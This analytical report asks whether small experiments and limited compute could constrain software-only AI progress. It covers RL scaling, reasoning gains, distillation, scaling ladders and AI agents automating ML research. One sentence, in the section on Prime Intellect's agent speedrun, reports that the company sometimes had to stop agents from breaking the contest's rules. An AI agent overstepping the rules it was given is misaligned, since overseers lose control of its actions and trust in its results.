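As R approaches the ceiling A, the compute needed grows without limit. In one comparison, Khatri's team raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final-layer outputs in 32-bit precision. If, for illustration, both recipes start at 0.30 with B = 1 and the same C_mid, the better recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.75× at a score of 0.40, 5.5× at 0.50 and about 90× at 0.519. Above 0.52, the old recipe can't match the new one with any amount of compute.

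Most changes the researchers tested had little effect on the ceiling and mainly altered how fast a run approached it. But allowing longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress and led to a higher final score, as did larger batches. A team that compared these settings only in short runs would choose the wrong ones. Longer runs can often reveal the problem before they finish, because curves the researchers fitted to the first half of a run usually predicted the second half well.

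These results all concern more reinforcement learning on one model, and there is much less evidence about model size. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover these results, calls model scale the most impactful way to scale up. Two models that differ in architecture as well as size are weak support for that claim, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger one.

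Results for the 32-bit fix suggest more directly that gains can depend on scale. When Khatri's team removed it from their finished recipe, the smaller model did about as well as before, but the larger one, Scout, did worse. The case against software-only acceleration depends on this pattern, though the test covered only one component in two models.

Forethought says nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning varies with scale, and doubts that a clean experiment is possible. The main value of reinforcement learning is probably in helping models with unfamiliar tasks, and there is no agreed way to measure that. It is also the last stage of training, so its effect depends on every earlier choice about data and training.

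### What reasoning training is worth

In *Quantifying the Algorithmic Improvement from Reasoning Models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated, for a single generation of models, how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. They fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then read off the compute matching the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 performed like a version of GPT-4o pretrained with about 9 times more compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

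Only part of the 10× comes from training. The rest comes from the long chains of intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. Ho and Berg infer from Anthropic's models, which can run with or without this extended thinking, that training and longer thinking contribute about equally, which works out to about 3× each. Extended thinking increased the number of tokens the model wrote by 10 to 20 times, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would need extra compute for that half of the gain each time it used the model.

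Ho and Berg had little data and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. About 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement. They studied models of roughly one generation, so their 10× figure doesn't rule out a gain of 2× at a hundredth of the compute or 50× at a hundred times more.

### The hidden compute in distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Synthetic data often works similarly, with a strong model writing text or worked solutions for a weaker one to learn from. In both cases, researchers who measure software progress typically count only the student's training compute, so the teacher's contribution looks like an improvement in algorithms or data.

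DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Because the teacher has to be trained first, the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation therefore did not reduce the compute needed to reach that capability for the first time. It does save compute, by more than 30× in this case, for anyone who can use an existing teacher, and one teacher can serve many students.

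Ho argues that if the largest model trained so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce much of its ability with less compute, but it doesn't produce a more capable model at 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of the fall in compute needed for a given capability may therefore be a delayed effect of larger training runs elsewhere. If the largest runs stopped growing, student models could catch up with the last generation of teachers, but after that, better teachers would have to come from better software.

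We don't know how much of the measured progress this explains. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Capability has also risen without larger training runs, which is evidence against the view that progress depends on scaling up. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 on most tests of reasoning and coding. According to *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5* (Edelman, Denain and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI achieved this with less training compute by focusing on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Ho attributes such gains more to better data than to scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit stops growing when compute stops growing.

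Such comparisons are an unreliable guide to the rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a gain of more than 200 million times in a year, and Ho doubts that the comparison reflects genuine software progress at all.

Total compute can also stay flat while one part of it grows rapidly. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. When reinforcement learning starts from such a small share, a developer can multiply it by ten and still cut the total by pretraining a smaller model. If the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with the compute used for it, GPT-5 is an example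 of scaling as well as of better software. Larger models may also have contributed, since Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

This kind of growth has a limit. If reinforcement learning starts at DeepSeek's 3.75% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings it to 38% and a second brings it to 375%. After that, further growth again requires more total compute. Edelman and colleagues therefore expected GPT-5 to be an exception and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

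## Can small experiments reveal what will work at large scale?

Small experiments can usually reveal a gain that grows with compute if researchers test several sizes and compare the trend. They are much less reliable for estimating how large the gain will be at the frontier, and they cannot reveal a benefit that appears only at scales larger than those tested. The published failures mostly concern changes that looked good in small models and disappointed in large ones, but the case against software-only acceleration depends on changes that look bad in small models and work in large ones.

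### Visible gains, hidden gains and early losses

Some gains, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, are already obvious at small scale and then grow. One competent small-scale comparison is enough to give researchers reason to keep pursuing such an idea, even if the comparison greatly understates the gain at large scale.

Other gains start out too small to detect. Loss falls slowly with compute, so even a useful compute-equivalent gain changes the loss only slightly. With the scaling exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern Transformer, a compute-equivalent gain of g lowers the reducible loss by a fraction 1 − g^(−0.093). Runs of the same recipe also finish with slightly different losses because each starts from different random weights. If these losses have standard deviation σ and the true difference between two methods is δ, researchers need about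 8 × (σ/δ)² runs of each method before the difference is twice its standard error. The table assumes, for illustration, that σ is 1% of the reducible loss.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Fall in reducible loss | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.2% | 1 |
| 1.2× | 1.7% | 3 |
| 1.1× | 0.9% | about 10 |
| 1.05× | 0.45% | about 40 |
| 1.02× | 0.18% | about 240 |

A gain of 1.05× at 10¹⁸ FLOP could be worth 40 runs if it grows with scale. If it grew as fast as the gain in the invented example at the start of this report, which used exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, it would reach about 26× at 10²⁵ FLOP.

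The hardest methods to evaluate with small experiments are those that lose at small scale but win at large scale. In the original version of the invented example, the new method loses at every budget below about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, although its deficit shrinks steadily. To find the crossover, a researcher has to keep testing a losing method at larger compute budgets. Many such methods will never win, because a shrinking penalty can level off at 1×, as it may for multi-query attention.

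Small experiments give even less warning when a method works only above a certain scale. A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on problems it never solves, so several runs below the scale at which it starts solving some would all show zero benefit, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

### How several small runs reveal a slope

To test whether a gain grows with compute, researchers can train both methods at several compute budgets and take the logarithm of the ratio of their reducible losses at each one. If both methods follow scaling laws, plotting these values against the logarithm of compute gives a straight line whose slope is the difference between the two exponents.

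The precision of that slope depends mainly on the range of budgets. The table is based on the same assumed 1% variation between runs, with one run per method at each budget.

| Budgets tested (FLOP) | Standard error of the exponent difference |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ | 0.029 |
| 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ | 0.0043 |
| 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ | 0.0029 |
| 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ | 0.0027 |

Two runs that differ in compute by a factor of two could not detect a true difference of 0.02. With four runs spanning three orders of magnitude, that difference would be about seven standard errors. The three smaller runs together add only 11% to the compute used by the largest. The two middle runs barely improve the precision, but they let researchers check whether the line is straight.

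By this standard, the 0.026 difference in exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found on eight GPUs is easy to detect, but the 0.004 difference between their modern and older Transformers is not.

Predicting the size of a gain at much larger scale is harder. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the gain in the example reaches about 80× at 10²⁶ FLOP. A team that used the four-budget design would predict it to within a factor of about 3.4 either way, or between 24× and 270×. Even the low end would be an excellent result and enough to justify a larger test. However, this range accounts only for random variation and assumes that both lines stay straight for another eight orders of magnitude. Repeating the small runs can't show whether either curve bends beyond the tested range.

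### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop ideas that later worked at large scale. It covers 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train models for the paper that introduced it, including ablations, and recorded the peak speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). By his count, an H100, a GPU that AI companies have used widely, performs about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

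| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| ZeRO (splits training data structures across chips to save memory) | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not known |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
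| Grouped-query attention (small groups of heads share keys and values) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,200 |
| DeepSeek's fine-grained experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | not known |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not known |

The Transformer is the most telling example because it has the largest known scale-dependent gain, yet finding it took no large experiment. "Attention Is All You Need" trained all its models on one machine with eight P100 GPUs, using a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much.

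Barnett mainly asked whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute, and concluded that caps alone would be unlikely to slow it dramatically. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at the capacity of eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 needed negligible FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their developers only had to check the speed over a few steps, sometimes on thousands of chips.

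Those nine are little evidence for or against step 2 of the case against software-only acceleration, because mathematically identical arithmetic is already known to give the right answer in a larger model. Barnett marks 13 innovations as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. Of the other 23, only seven took less than 10²¹ FLOP to develop, and the median for the 23 was about 5.5 × 10²¹. All seven date from before 2022, and each of the 15 non-equivalent innovations since then took more than 10²¹ FLOP.

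Missing data also makes the hardware result look better than it should. Barnett has a hardware figure for only 23 innovations, 14 of which used at most 8,000 TFLOP/s, or about eight H100s. The 13 without a figure include nine of the 11 innovations that used the most FLOP, and few of those nine were probably developed on a single eight-GPU machine.

Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year. Performance per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that requires training runs will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware capacity will be about 1,000 H100s. Both are still 10 to 100 times less than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

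Barnett's catalogue seems to overstate how much compute the ideas required. Researchers with more chips tend to run more and larger experiments, so their compute use can rise even if new ideas don't need more. Barnett expects that under a cap on compute they would test at smaller scales and stop unpromising runs sooner. His totals also sum many runs, so the largest single experiment behind each paper was smaller than the total.

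Two omissions bias Barnett's estimates in the opposite direction. He counts only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed trials and early exploration. He also leaves out work done after the paper that introduced the idea, although later teams often used much more compute to confirm that it still worked in larger models. The eight GPUs used for the Transformer paper were enough to show that the design worked well for translation, but it took years of further work to establish that it would keep improving up to GPT-4.

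For step 2, the bigger problem is selection bias. Every innovation in the catalogue succeeded at large scale and looked good enough at small scale for someone to publish it. A method that works at 10²⁵ FLOP but fails at 10¹⁹ would never have entered the list. The catalogue shows that small experiments have found many important ideas, but not how many they missed. It also covers only pretraining and open models, so it leaves out whatever the largest laboratories kept private.

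### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A comparison between two methods is fair only if both use good settings, and the best settings change with model size. The learning rate matters most. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, and training becomes unstable if it is too high. Developers can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but they don't have enough compute to do that for a run that uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

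The Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, is a rule for adapting a small model's learning rate to a larger one. As a layer gets wider, each output adds up contributions from more inputs, so the same change to every weight has a larger combined effect. μP compensates by lowering the learning rate as width grows. In its simplest form, it multiplies each linear layer's learning rate by the base width divided by the actual width. If a developer finds the best rate at a width of 256, those layers would use a sixteenth of it at a width of 4,096. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended the method to Adam, the family of optimisers that includes AdamW, and tested it on translation, language-model pretraining and image classification. Developers tune a small "proxy" model and copy its settings to the large "target" model without tuning again.

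Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, tested the simple version of μP at Google DeepMind. It kept the best learning rate constant as models grew, but the models did not reach a lower loss and still needed a separate fix to train stably at high learning rates. μP helps developers choose settings for a larger version of a design, but it does not show whether that design will keep its advantage over another. Good settings do remove one common source of error when comparing designs.

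The same tests included a small example of a change whose effect reverses with scale. One optional part of μP divides attention scores by the size of each head instead of by its square root. On its own, this change slightly lowered the loss of the smallest model but raised the loss of the largest.

### Provoking large-model failures in small models

Some changes are valuable because they prevent failures that are rare in small models. Comparing losses at small scale would put the gain from these changes near 1×. Wortsman and colleagues found a way to observe several of these benefits at small scale.

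One such failure arises in attention. For each pair of tokens, the model multiplies a vector from one token (the query) by a vector from the other (the key) to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores grow very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and learning breaks down. A team training an image model with 22 billion parameters ran into this problem and fixed it by normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them, a step called qk-layernorm.

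Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in much smaller models by raising the learning rate. Larger models failed at lower rates, so by testing a range of rates in small models they could work out where larger ones would fail. The fix, qk-layernorm, also worked at small scale, allowing a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

They then predicted a failure before it happened:

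1. They recorded the largest attention score after 2,000 training steps in models of several sizes and at several learning rates.
2. Every run whose score passed 10,000 eventually diverged, meaning that its loss blew up.
3. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve of score against model size. At a rate of 0.01, the curve passed 10,000 at the next size up.
4. They trained a model of that size, with 4.8 billion parameters. It diverged, and its largest score was close to the predicted value.

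To check the threshold, they forced attention scores of different sizes on a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss got worse when scores reached about 1,000. At 10,000, the model did worse than one that predicts each token from only the previous token.

The group also looked for poorly documented problems. AdamW divides the average gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change) by a measure of the gradient's typical size plus a tiny constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸. The constant has almost no effect when gradients are much larger than ε, but it halves the update when a typical gradient is as small as ε. Gradients shrank as models grew and as learning rates rose, and at the largest settings they were close to 10⁻⁸. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. The same change would have made almost no difference in a small model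 at an ordinary learning rate.

The method depends on tracking quantities inside the model, such as attention scores and gradient sizes, because these can show a trend while the loss still looks normal. It also depends on knowing which quantities to track, and large training runs had already revealed both of the failures that the group reproduced first. The ε problem was new, but 0.3 is an unusually high learning rate, so the experiment does not show how much the change would help in an ordinary large run. The study did not cover sudden spikes in loss, another common problem in large runs.

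### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5

Developers of very large models combine these techniques in what they often call a scaling ladder. They test a candidate change at one size, move it to a larger one if it helps, and repeat until the test model is close in size to the final run.

The best public description of such a process concerns OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and most of it comes second-hand from a video discussion among the developers. In *Behind GPT-4.5*, a consultancy article written with help from AI, Hamamoto (2026) says the team began about a year before training. It started from GPT-4's configuration, which it already trusted, and added new elements one at a time, checking that each still helped as the scale grew. *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made summary of the same video, also mentions a year of preparation and scaling studies to check that benefits persisted. *GPT 4.5*, a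 set of notes on the discussion, quotes a team member as saying that OpenAI had "a number of very large de-risking runs".

Such runs use much less compute than the mistakes they prevent would waste. If each rung used ten times more compute than the one below and the top rung used a tenth of the final run's compute, the whole ladder would use about 11% as much compute as the final run. That covers one candidate, or one bundle of candidates. A developer with hundreds of ideas has to drop most of them on the lower rungs, where ideas that help only at large scale look worst.

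The final result seems to have matched the forecast. In a conversation reported by The Decoder, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company can project the improvement from an extra order of magnitude of compute and efficiency gains, and that the new model was what he would expect of a GPT-4.5. Chen was describing his own company's product, and his claim concerns the recipe as a whole, which can follow the overall trend even if several of its components work less well than expected.

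Predicting the loss is also easier than predicting whether anyone will want the model. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow points out that GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a model 50 times cheaper. OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's retirement within about six weeks of releasing it. The text used to measure the loss matters too. In the *GPT 4.5* notes, the team warns that if the test text resembles the training text, a change that helps the model memorise will appear to make it smarter. OpenAI therefore liked to test on its own internal code, which it knew was not in the training data.

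### Documented failures of transfer

Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho quotes this remark in an essay for Epoch AI as a reason to think that compute for large experiments limits progress. According to Deciphr AI, GPT-4.5's developers were also surprised by how differently the various parts of their work scaled.

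Paino's remark describes false positives, ideas that pass a small test and fail a large one. These waste the compute of a larger check, but a laboratory with a scaling ladder will usually catch them. Step 2 of the case against software-only acceleration requires false negatives, good ideas that fail the small test. Nobody catches these, because they are dropped before a large test could show that they work.

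Most of the documented failures of small experiments are false positives or close to them, meaning that something looked good at small scale but did not hold up at large scale. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data came from small models and misled developers for two years. The μP variant that changed the scaling of attention scores helped the smallest model and hurt the largest. The better-documented false negatives are weak examples. The optimiser Sophia tended to lose to AdamW at small compute and win slightly at larger compute, and longer answers slowed reinforcement learning at first but led to a higher final score.

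This imbalance is weak evidence that false negatives are rare, because we would expect few documented cases even if they were common. A developer who scales up a promising idea and is disappointed has a result to report, but one who drops an idea at 10¹⁸ FLOP has nothing to report and would learn that dropping it was a mistake only by running the large experiment anyway.

Large runs also expose faults that have nothing to do with the algorithm. Suppose a fault hits each GPU about once in 100,000 hours. It would occur every 17 months on average in an eight-GPU experiment, but every hour on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI traced several seemingly unrelated symptoms to one bug in PyTorch, the software library it used for training. The bug was in a simple function that adds up numbers, and the developers had ranked it as the least likely explanation. It caused a crash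 only once every hundred or thousand steps, so a short test could easily have missed it. A fixed stock of chips would reduce this risk, since developers would no longer be moving to clusters ten times larger than any they had run before.

### How small is small?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that limited compute for experiments may not stop software-only acceleration. He considers the objection that progress might depend on near-frontier experiments, which he defines as tests close in size to the largest training runs, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments at a fixed level of capability, but the number of near-frontier experiments they can run on a fixed stock of chips stays the same.

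Davidson has two replies. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. Second, the objection "proves too much". The number of near-frontier experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

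Henry Josephson, in his essay for Epoch AI, calls this a fair point but suspects that it overlooks how much larger "small" experiments have become. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to a full GPT-4 run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had for their experiments a few years ago. He thinks such mid-sized experiments, combined with researchers' judgement and theory, probably give enough signal to identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier runs.

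Davidson and Josephson both believe in extrapolation, but they disagree about why it has worked. Davidson argues that a test can be an ever smaller fraction of the final run, while Josephson argues that extrapolation has worked because tests kept getting bigger in absolute terms. The past decade can't settle this because, at Barnett's growth rate, both trends happened together. If experiments grew 2.53× a year while the training compute of notable models grew 4.1×, then over ten years the typical experiment became about 125 times smaller relative to the models it was meant to inform, and more than 10,000 times larger in FLOP.

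With a fixed stock of chips, the largest runs could no longer outgrow the experiments, so researchers would not have to extrapolate further than they do now. But the experiments could no longer grow in raw FLOP either, unless researchers ran fewer of them.

Davidson's evidence that progress did not slow also has a weakness. Growth in compute alone raises the measured value of old ideas such as the Transformer, so measured progress could have continued at a similar pace during the decade even if researchers discovered new ideas more slowly.

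Josephson's mid-sized experiments would predict gains at large scale more accurately than small ones. Five hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of peak speed perform about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the total DeepSeek used for the experiments in its paper on fine-grained experts. With four budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP and the same 1% variation as before, the predicted gain at 10²⁶ would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.8, compared with 3.4 for a team limited to 10¹⁸. More importantly, the curves would have to stay straight for three more orders of magnitude instead of eight. One week on those chips uses about 0.1% of the compute of a frontier run, so a large developer can run many such tests. An independent researcher with eight GPUs would need more than a year for each one.

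## What have AI agents found by running small experiments?

AI agents experimenting on small models have found a few dozen training improvements, mostly faster code or better settings. Code that computes the same result faster stays correct in a model of any size, but tuned settings may need retuning as models grow. Agents have found few new architectures or training objectives, which are the improvements most at risk from scale dependence because their advantage may grow, shrink or reverse in larger models.

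### Faster code

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known example, a system that searches for better programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the next round of proposals builds on the best versions. The models suggest hundreds or thousands of modifications for each task, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

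AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's code. This made the operation, or kernel, run 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The search didn't need a small test model, because engineers can time a kernel on its own. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%.

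Agents have made similar discoveries in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the contest's 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human. Intology's agent, Locus, fused the steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster Lab's agent, Aster, improved how kernels access memory. Another agent, Hiverge, made training across several chips more efficient and changed the gates on the model's skip connections. Nobody has disclosed how many trials these agents ran or how much compute they used.

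Anthropic's best-known result on training code also belongs in this group. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

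The rise from 3× to 52× is good evidence that the models have become better at optimising code, but weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic could train its own models. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. A large run that already uses 40% of its chips' peak speed could gain at most 2.5× from faster code.

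### Tuned recipes

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent loose on nanochat, his small open training recipe. His method, which he calls autoresearch, is a simple loop:

1. The agent changes the training script.
2. It trains a model for five minutes.
3. If the validation loss falls, it keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change.

At that pace an agent can run about 100 trials overnight, as Garry's List notes. After about 700 trials on a 12-layer model, the agent had kept 20 changes. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

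The newsletter The AI Corner reports that all 20 changes were real improvements and transferred to larger models. If they contributed equally, each saved only about 0.6% of the larger model's training time. Single noisy runs can't reliably detect gains that small, so the agent may have kept some changes by luck. The 24-layer result is strong evidence only for the 20 changes combined.

The retest was a modest step up in scale, using about 24 or 190 times as much GPU time as one trial, depending on whether the trials ran on eight GPUs or one. Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, puts the GPT-2-level run at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as much as all the experiments in the original Transformer paper combined. For comparison, the last human entry on the project's leaderboard before the agent's cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, by switching to a different training dataset.

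Tuning on a small model can give the wrong batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update of its weights) for a larger one. In one published autoresearch run of 83 trials, the first change the agent kept halved the batch from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. A few weeks earlier, Karpathy had doubled the batch for a 26-layer model. According to the nanochat documentation on Mintlify, he had tuned the original batch of half a million tokens for 12 layers, and doubling it cut training time by 5.2%. The agent's five-minute limit may have favoured many small updates. The nanochat recipe now adjusts the batch to the model's depth automatically, and Karpathy accepts only changes that work at every depth.

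The fourth agent record in the speedrun also came from tuning. An agent called Station raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter passages. It also found that compiled code had been silently ignoring one setting, a bug humans had missed for months. METR rated all four agent records as shallow or moderate in depth, but noted that recent human records look much the same, so four cases aren't enough to show that agents have shallower ideas.

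In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, the AI company Prime Intellect describes a far larger search. For two weeks in spring 2026, it let two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on a version of the speedrun that fixes the model and data. Contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimiser, the initial weights and a few settings.

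The agents ran about 10,000 experiments on the 124-million-parameter model, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. At 40% of peak speed, that comes to roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.02% of a frontier run. The standard Muon optimiser needs 3,500 steps, and the public record at the start was 3,225, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. By the end, human contestants had reached 2,990 steps, Codex 2,950 and Claude 2,930.

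Claude beat the best human record by 2%, using several components that human contestants had published during the search. The company intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules. It did not report testing the winning recipes on a larger model. METR points out that Muon began as a human entry in the speedrun, so an optimiser found at 124 million parameters can transfer to very large models, but nobody has shown that the agents' recipes do.

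The agents also rejected ideas after testing them poorly. When they tried a new optimiser, they often failed to retune basic settings such as the learning rate first, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents dropped promising ideas as a result. For example, they gave up on the Shampoo/SOAP family of optimisers in the first round, although both final recipes contain a form of SOAP. This looks like a false negative caused by how the agents tested the idea, and a better-tuned test of the same size might have avoided it.

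Newer models do better on the same task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison, covers 153 runs by 18 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the steps from a baseline of 3,290 to 2,726 in 8.7 days. The human record had by then fallen to 2,600. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents in 2025 struggled even to re-implement known speedrun records from detailed hints.

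In June, CLS (2026) claimed in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that a single system from the company Recursive had achieved the best results on nanochat, the speedrun and a set of kernel benchmarks. The claim is preliminary, and the company is reporting on its own system.

### New designs

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. He replied that one such method, neural architecture search, was not nearly as powerful as autoresearch (Fortune, 2026). An AutoML system usually varies designs at random or by evolutionary rules, while an agent can read research and form hypotheses.

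Karpathy's second round offers some support. He told the agent to look for ideas in the public code of the nanoGPT speedrun, and it made structural changes, including a "smear gate" and a "backout" skip connection, as well as tuning settings. The round cut the time to match GPT-2 from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. However, the ideas for the structural changes came from a project that humans had built.

To test originality, Prime Intellect ran one round in which its agents could pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check, so they couldn't simply recombine published methods. The agents generated many ideas, but none beat the baseline.

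*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes the strongest published example of an agent-designed architecture. The research team was 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with private notes and a profile from a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. An agent proposed a change, two others reviewed it, and another wrote the code. The system then trained the new design from scratch at about 150 million parameters. The team evaluated 63 candidates in 80 rounds.

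The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a linear attention design that stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size matrix. Their best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory, a vector that supplies the same context to every query. After each token, CFDN first updates the vector using the prediction error, then updates the matrix to correct the error that remains. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which improved language modelling but hurt retrieval. Another agent noticed the trade-off and reversed the order.

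Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and competing models at 1.3 billion parameters, using about 56 times as much compute. The table includes perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Measure | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
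| Common-sense accuracy | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Synthetic retrieval accuracy | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

CFDN beats GDN2 on every measure at the larger size, but its lead in perplexity shrinks from 3.1% to 1.9% on WikiText and from 4.4% to 1.6% on LAMBADA. The compute-equivalent gain may not have shrunk, though. If the irreducible loss on WikiText is 1.69, the value in the Chinchilla formula, CFDN's reducible loss is about 1.7% below GDN2's at the small size and 1.8% below it at the large one. At both sizes, that gain is worth about 1.14× as much compute. One run per size is too few to tell whether the gain stays flat, slowly grows or slowly fades.

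CFDN raised retrieval accuracy from 29% to 50% on the quick test that guided the search, but only from 26% to 30% on the full evaluation at the same model size. The two tests score answers differently, and the best of 63 candidates will tend to score too high on the test used to pick it. Liu and colleagues also ran a separate search that scored only language modelling. The resulting design did much better on LAMBADA and worse on everything else.

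Liu and colleagues scaled up only the search's winner, so the retest doesn't show how the rejected candidates would have performed at the larger size. Their comparison with older designs suggests that rankings can change with scale. Of the four architectures they tested, GDN2 had the highest common-sense accuracy at 150 million parameters and the lowest at 1.3 billion. The gaps are only a point or two and could be noise, but a design that ranked poorly in the small test could have done well in the larger one.

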